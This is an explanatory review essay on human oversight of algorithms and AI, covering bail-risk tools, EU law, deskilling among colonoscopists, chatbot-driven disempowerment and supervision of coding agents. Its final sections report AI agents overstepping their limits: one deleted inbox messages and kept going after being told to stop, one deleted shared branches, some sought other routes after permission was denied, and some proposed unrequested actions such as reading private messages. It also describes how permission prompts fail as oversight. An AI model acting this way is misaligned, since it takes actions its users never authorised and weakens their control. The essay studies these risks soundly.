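The successful tenth were about as lenient and experienced as the rest but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts outside the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the other judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

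Judges would have trouble finding out which group they belong to, because a released defendant who offends comes back to court, but they can't learn whether a defendant kept in jail would have behaved if released.

This finding can be reconciled with the Wisconsin trial, in which the tool alone would have done worse than the judges did. The tool did worse mostly because it recommended bail so often, and an algorithm can rank people well but have its cutoff in the wrong place. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of fault by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin judges also heard more about each case before deciding. Together, the two studies suggest that judges may be better at deciding how many people to release than at choosing the exceptions.

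### Following a score for cover

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them, regardless of how accurate they think it is. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell on average after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for shorter sentences. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

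*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when recommendations were added to the predictions, although the predictions stayed the same. Albright, who studied the change using cases from 2011 to 2013, concludes that recommendations have their own effect on decisions.

The medical experiments left open whether responsibility makes people follow advice more or less, but elections offer some evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants when the algorithm recommended it. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote. Public scrutiny therefore made judges follow the algorithm more, but misconduct hardly changed. Scrutiny might have made them follow it less if voters had been angrier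 about needless detention than about crime.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials can also follow a machine selectively, accepting its advice when it confirms what they already believe about a group of people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever adviser it came from.

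These participants were not officials, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants. They again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the repeat shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence even without a scandal.

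Someone with automation bias favours the machine's output whoever it concerns, while someone who adheres selectively gives it more weight when she likes the conclusion. The selective adherent is therefore following her own prejudice and using the output to justify it.

Suppose a tool predicts poor performance for 100 minority teachers and 100 other teachers, and is wrong about 30 in each group. An official who cannot tell which predictions are wrong acts on 80 per cent of those about the minority teachers and 50 per cent of those about the others. She will wrongly penalise 24 minority teachers and 15 others, although the tool's error rate is the same for both groups. Her average rate of following the tool, 65 per cent, does not show this difference.

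However, the comparison with a human expert doesn't rule out every kind of automation bias. If people ignored good evidence equally often with either adviser, they would still be relying too much on the machine. The experiments show only that labelling the advice as an algorithm's didn't increase the bias.

There is some evidence of selective leniency in real courts. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the Virginia score on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards black defendants with the same scores. The defendants may also have differed in ways that weren't recorded.

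### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, but these come with safeguards. For example, someone who has consented can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

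The word "solely" leaves a loophole in the rule. An organisation could have an employee approve every output and claim that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how the agency had scored her. SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid explaining the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could not explain it.

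This test concerns influence rather than the formal right to decide, and influence is hard to establish. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That shows how often lenders' decisions agreed with the score, but they might have refused many of the same people without it, after looking at their income and debts.

American courts have also relied on the judge's continued discretion. *Assessing Risk* recounts the case of a defendant named Loomis, who argued that a private company's secret scoring method violated his right to due process. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016, partly because the judge had other reasons for it, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

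The EU's AI Act goes further by specifying what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias. The high-risk uses in Annex III include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and some assistance to judges.

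These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For the uses in Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Organisations that provide or use AI must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

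Awareness of automation bias will probably help only a little, since explaining the errors in advance only partly protected the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment. Article 14 also singles out over-reliance, but most of the judges in the bail study did harm by overruling the algorithm. Warning such a judge about automation bias could make her more confident in her mistaken decisions to overrule it.

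### Whether oversight protects people or institutions

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision and leave the system unchanged. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

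The bail study supports the first part of his argument, since most judges made worse decisions by departing from the algorithm. The Wisconsin trial is less favourable to it, because judges who could overrule the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. His claim about legitimation is harder to test, because that would require knowing which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human overseer.

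The official may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control, and that this protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A benefits officer with hundreds of files to approve could likewise be held formally responsible for errors she had no time to find.

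Political cover moves blame the other way, from the judge to the score, but it too can encourage people to follow the machine. An official who expects punishment for overruling a correct warning and sympathy for following a wrong one has a reason to follow even warnings she doubts. The law can give her the power to overrule them without changing that incentive.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a power to overrule is useful even if officials seldom use it well unprompted, because it gives the affected person somebody who can correct a mistake. If a defendant's score includes another man's conviction because the two share a name, the defendant can point this out, and the judge has only to check one fact. That is much easier than searching every file for errors that may not be there. An official who is poor at routine monitoring might therefore be quite good at hearing appeals.

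Green could accept this and still object to agencies that use the official's approval to justify the original decision. The reply also depends on people knowing that a score affected them and what went into it. SCHUFA and the company in the Loomis case had refused to disclose in full what went into their scores. An appeal can also correct only the mistakes that someone reports, and a defendant who appears by video for less than five minutes, after the judge has already decided, has little chance to report one.

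## Whether long use weakens the ability to overrule

Being able to overrule a machine helps only people who can tell when it is wrong. Most experiments on machine advice last a single session, so they test people whose skills are intact. Someone who uses a machine every day for years may lose the ability to do the task without it, a loss researchers call deskilling.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied people running industrial processes, explained how this could happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to watch the machine, which is exhausting, and step in when it meets something it can't handle. These rare moments tend to be the hardest in the job, but the operator is out of practice because the machine has been doing the routine work that kept her skills up. Bainbridge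 concluded that operators need more training after automation than before it.

A doctor's loss of skill is easy to overlook while the AI is working. Suppose an AI finds 90 of every 100 growths in patients' bowels, and a doctor finds 70 per cent of all growths, including 70 per cent of those the AI misses. Together they find 97. If years of using the AI reduce the doctor's own rate to 50 per cent, they still find 95, and her hospital will hardly notice the difference. But when the AI is out of order, she will find only 50 of every 100 growths, where she once found 70.

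### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by drawing a box around suspicious tissue on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' work without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

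| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The last row makes this fall harder to interpret. These doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before they ever used it, even though AI raised detection by about 8 points on average in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The slight drop with AI could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become so much less careful that AI couldn't make up for it, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Fewer adenomas would also explain some of the fall without AI.

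The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and still found a fall in detection. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the records lacked a reason for the examination for 37 per cent of patients. The doctors were also busier, so they may have paid less attention to each patient.

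About half of the fall came from a single centre, where detection dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent. If an unusually good quarter had raised that centre's first figure, the rate would have fallen again without any AI, an effect called regression to the mean. Data from similar centres that never received the AI would have helped to settle the cause, because any fall there in the same months must have come from something else.

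Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to discount other causes that build up over time, but it also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the box and searched less actively when it wasn't there, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. A lapse of attention would harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it might be quicker to reverse.

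### After the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

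| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the uncertainty is large enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by about 5 percentage points, which is close to the drop the Polish study found.

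Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The Polish doctors may also have missed mainly small growths, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per patient didn't change. The Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed such a loss. And the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to rely on it.

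The inexperienced doctors' result is harder to interpret. By the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, and people normally improve with that much practice. Using the AI could have held back some of that improvement and left their results looking unchanged. Two of these doctors also did fewer than 20 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. That study has the same weakness, because three years of practice could have hidden some harm. Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal that doesn't show that any loss is lasting. That seems fair, and the Norwegian trial gives some reason to hope that any loss is temporary.

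*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether such a loss would matter. He told Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that new technologies have often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors did in the eighteenth century.

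Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, replies that people need to supervise AI over the long term. Developers train an algorithm on data from one period, and it can get worse as the world changes. His reply seems right as long as doctors are the ones who have to notice the decline. A doctor can usually tell when her stethoscope has broken, but when an AI starts to miss growths, the only sign she sees is that it draws fewer boxes.

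### Inheriting the machine's mistakes

People can also get worse at a task while still practising it, if they practise the AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the people who had help later did the task alone, they made the same errors as the AI. They could have avoided them, because the AI's errors were noticeable and the task had a clear rule that people applied well without help.

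*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three newer experiments that tested whether a warning prevents this. Participants looked at invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and judged whether a patient was ill by which colour was more common. They judged 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong whenever the split between the colours was 40 to 60. Vicente and Matute measured inherited bias by how often participants misjudged samples with this split after the AI's advice was removed.

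In the first experiment, 175 people read one of two descriptions of the same AI. Those told it was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its wrong advice less, and inherited less of its bias, than those told it was right 80 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced how much bias people inherited. The third added a group who worked without AI from the start. That group still made fewer errors than people who had the AI and a warning, so the warnings reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

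These encounters were brief and involved an invented disease, whereas a doctor would bring years of training to a real one. But something similar may have happened among real clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the AI's criteria and adopted them. Clinicians can learn usefully this way when the AI's criteria are better than their own. But if they adopt criteria that are wrong, they no longer disagree with the AI when it applies them, and so have no reason to overrule it.

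When people inherit an AI's errors, its influence also becomes harder to measure. In a judge-adviser experiment, a person who has inherited the AI's error would give the AI's answer before seeing any advice. The experimenter would record a confident first opinion that matched the AI's, and could not tell that it had come from the AI.

### Beliefs, values and actions in conversations with Claude

Finding growths is a narrow skill, but people who ask a chatbot about their relationships or their health could lose something broader, such as the habit of deciding for themselves what matters to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

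They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might know what she thinks but be short of time, and let the AI write a public comment that misstates her position.

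Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and deference disempowers people only if it leaves them with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their values. Sharma and colleagues treat deskilling the same way. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered.

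The definition therefore depends on the beliefs and choices people end up with, not on how independently they reached them. The woman with the bonus could have paid exactly what the chatbot recommended without being disempowered, if it was right about the interest and the payment suited what she cared about. If she had argued with it throughout but still come away with a false belief about her loan, she would have been disempowered to some extent.

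A user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They rated it as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user systematically left moral judgements to Claude. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
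| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 40 per cent of the conversations they studied involved programming, which seldom raised the problem and so lowered the averages. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health, had moderate or severe potential for distortion of some kind.

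Some users had Claude write romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. They seem to have sent many of these messages unchanged. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 per cent), and signs that a user had taken on a false belief appeared in about 720 (0.048 per cent). The real numbers are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

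Anthropic stresses that Claude wasn't pushing these users. They asked it what to do or say, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. In that sense the users led, but they did so by handing the decision to Claude.

### Why the ratings don't warn anyone

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than other conversations. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. But users who had acted on false beliefs remained satisfied, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

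This pattern could make the problem worse because AI companies use people's ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained on such preferences to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On invented prompts, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers can't say whether they caused the rise. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Users may also have complained less about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would leave other problems as a larger share of the rated conversations.

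All these figures depend on ratings by an AI, Claude Opus 4.5. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would fail only where the human said "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a few errors could distort the figures. If Claude mistakenly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to one harmless conversation in 2,000, mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in that category. An earlier filter caused errors in the other direction by removing about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

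Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the conversations came from its service, so outsiders would need the company's help to repeat the analysis. But the company has little to gain from exaggerating how often its product harms people.

A more basic problem is that the ratings of disempowerment potential don't distinguish disempowerment from sensible deference, though the definition was meant to. A user who regularly asks "what should I do" about important decisions gets a moderate rating whether or not the advice suits her values. The study also followed conversations rather than people. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence on Claude, but a single transcript can't show whether using Claude had weakened the person's judgement or she had turned to it because she was already struggling.

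### From individuals to institutions

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from individuals to whole societies. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI will become better than people at more and more jobs, including making the things that shape culture. Competition will push people out of the roles that keep the economy and other institutions running. As institutions depend less on people, people will lose the ability to keep those institutions in line with human values. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Each step could be an ordinary decision to use whatever works best, so it could happen without any AI seizing power.

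The argument assumes that people influence institutions partly by being needed. A hospital has to take some notice of its nurses because it can't run without them, and nurses who object to a policy can refuse to carry it out. If AI did their work, the hospital could ignore them.

Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people working with AI compete against people working alone. If AI makes a team faster, the team could win even if its output reflects its members' values less well. More and more important work would then drift from what anyone wanted, even though people were still officially doing it.

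People may not need to be useful to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments listen to them because they vote. If people kept their votes and owned the companies that used AI, they might control institutions that no longer needed their labour. But pensioners have so far lived in societies that depended on other people's work and taxes, so their example doesn't show how a government would treat citizens if it didn't need anyone's work or taxes.

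AI could also give people more influence. A citizen with a good AI adviser could find out how a proposed law would affect her and write a better objection to it. This would help only if the adviser served her interests and she could tell when it didn't. Governments could also reserve certain decisions for people by law. But a country or company that kept those decisions for people might lose ground to rivals that didn't, and the bail study showed that officials with the power to overrule a machine may use that power badly.

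The evidence is much better for the first steps in this process than for the later ones. Some people do hand personal decisions to a chatbot and regret it, and in experiments people have kept repeating an AI's errors after they stopped using it. Researchers still disagree about whether experts lose their unaided skill. If the Norwegian result holds up, individual doctors may recover within months of giving up the AI. The loss could be much harder for an institution to reverse, because a hospital that had stopped teaching doctors to work without AI would have no doctors with an earlier skill to regain.

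None of these studies tested whether teams whose work departs from their members' values outcompete other teams, or whether institutions respond less to people they no longer need as much. Testing the second claim would require following institutions for years. Researchers could, for example, compare benefits offices that hand decisions to AI at different times, and check whether each office becomes slower to correct its mistakes or to change course when voters ask it to.

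## Whether people who instruct AI agents remain in charge of them

People may be unable to control a machine that is carrying out their orders, even though they seem to have better grounds for feeling in control than people who take a machine's advice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that programs could already learn to beat their own programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours. This was his answer to the common belief that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it, and that its makers could therefore always step in and change what it did. He also worried that people might work out why a machine did something only after it had finished, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

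People also have to know when to stop a machine. Wiener wrote that if someone programs a bottle factory to produce as much as possible, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The EU's AI Act is due to give overseers of high-risk AI the power to stop a system. That power would not have prevented the bankruptcy in Wiener's example, because the owner could already switch the factory off at any time but did not know that he should.

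Wiener concluded that people who can't correct a machine in time should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The factory owner asked for bottles when he wanted sales, but the mistake would have done little harm if he had checked the warehouse every Friday. Steering closely gives people a chance to notice a bad instruction, though the example of the investors who steered an AI adviser towards riskier portfolios suggests that it doesn't guarantee good results.

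In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. On several other occasions in 2026, agents went beyond what people had authorised.

### One coding task

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An AI adviser makes a recommendation and leaves the person to act on it. An agent plans and carries out the steps towards a goal the person has set, though the person may have to approve some of those steps.

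Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of a project's code, where someone can work on a change without disturbing the rest. The agent searched the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. With some invented details, the whole task might go like this:

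1. Instruction. A developer types "clean up old branches". She has chosen the goal, but hasn't said what counts as old or whether she means the shared branches.
2. Plan. The agent proposes to delete every branch that nobody has changed for six months. She thinks this over and agrees. The agent suggested the limit, but she knows what it is and could change it.
3. Proposed command. The agent writes a command that finds such branches on the shared server and deletes them. She had no part in choosing the server.
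4. Approval. The software shows her the command and asks whether to run it. She has approved a dozen harmless commands that morning, and she approves this one. She can't tell which branches it will delete, because it contains a search pattern instead of their names.
5. Result. The agent reports that it has deleted 40 branches. The list looks tidy, so she moves on. A week later, a colleague can't find his unfinished work.

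She answered every question the software showed her, but the agent still made the decision that mattered to her colleague. Approval prompts can be even less informative than the one she saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

This division of labour seems to be typical. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an AI model sorted the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it). These shares don't show how much each decision mattered, since the choice of server and the name of a temporary file would presumably both count as execution.

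### How approval becomes a routine

A typical Claude Code session contains about four prompts from the user, and each prompt sets off about ten actions. Many actions, such as reading a file, need no permission, but some users face hundreds of permission requests in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The paper examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission request had given the user too little information.

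Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day to approve an AI agent's commands, and checking each one properly takes 20 seconds, or 67 minutes a day in total. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she would find about one a week, after about five and a half hours of checking. On most days she would find nothing, so she would have good reason to think she was wasting her time. She might even be right, if the damage from a harmful command usually took less time than that to repair. But some commands can do far more damage, and she can't tell in advance which ones.

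Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 per cent. Most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped checking. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they don't agree to everything. They may reject plans more often because plans are written in ordinary language, arrive less often and probably contain more to disagree with.

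An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same post provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

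The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Some of the drop during sessions could also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts, which would mean the testers who reached 50 were less careful from the start. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people did. Even so, if real developers caught three times the testers' 13.6 per cent, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

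People who approve every request don't necessarily trust the agent. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, since agents look for another way to do the task when someone denies them permission. This is useful if the person objected only to a particular command, but someone who objected to the agent's goal may have to refuse several times.

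Developers can also review an agent's code carefully but not its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review wouldn't have saved the colleague's branch, because deleting a branch leaves no trace in the code the agent writes.

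Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. It seems unlikely that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more approval requests to handle. The survey relied on self-reported habits and used volunteers rather than a representative sample.

### What experienced users do

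People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's prompt until Claude stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

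Anthropic suggests this means that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some would take it to mean instead that people check less as they grow used to the agent, much as the students in the cockpit experiment neglected their gauges. Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews with 17 experienced developers, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), also support Anthropic's interpretation. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A developer who has told the agent never to touch the shared server has less need to read every command.

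Interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt to stop a bad action, so she could interrupt more often without paying more attention. People also interrupt for other reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), but 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

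Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's later study found that a prompt led to about 5 actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If new users resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, new users interrupt 1.0 times per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. The comparison is rough because the study judged expertise by the task, and a long-standing user can be a novice at something new. But it shows that people can interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of the agent's actions.

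People can intervene less often in an agent's work without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People have less to correct if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Whether users can supervise an agent by interrupting it depends on the kind of mistake it makes. One user in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, asked an agent to update a README, the file that describes a project. The agent started running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Anyone watching would have noticed that mistake. The deletion of the wrong branches was harder to notice because it looked like the task the developer had asked for.

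Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this difference with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence of a defect. In earlier interviews with 12 AI users, one said they did not go through much of what the agent did "unless it is not working".

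Experienced users may therefore supervise well when a problem is visible and check less when it isn't. Knowledge of the subject seems to help once something has gone wrong. In Anthropic's data, 15 per cent of experts' troubled sessions ended in success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4 per cent of novices' sessions. But the AI model that rated people's expertise based its ratings partly on whether they corrected Claude, so rescuing a session may itself have raised a person's rating. A better test would be to plant a silent error in the work of new and experienced users and record who stopped it before it did damage.

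### Approving things nobody asked for

Most of this evidence comes from people who can at least read the code. Yan instead tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set it. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond those tasks.

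One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The last group set its own rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Everyone read the same plain descriptions of the agent's proposed actions.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
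|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 40% |
| An AI model, which passed some actions to the person | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 60% |

People who wrote rules for the agent mostly used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups. Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment, and people may have been more casual than usual because the agent couldn't touch their real accounts.

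Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Without it, the share of unrequested actions that went ahead in that group falls from 40 to 32 per cent. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent read private messages that no task required. The agent had proposed this, and a yes-or-no prompt made agreeing as easy as refusing.

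People in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between the groups. Their feeling of control didn't reflect how much the agent did beyond its tasks. The feeling wasn't necessarily false, since people approved most of those actions, but it would be a poor way to tell whether an agent was choosing its own goals.

### When a vague goal suits the person

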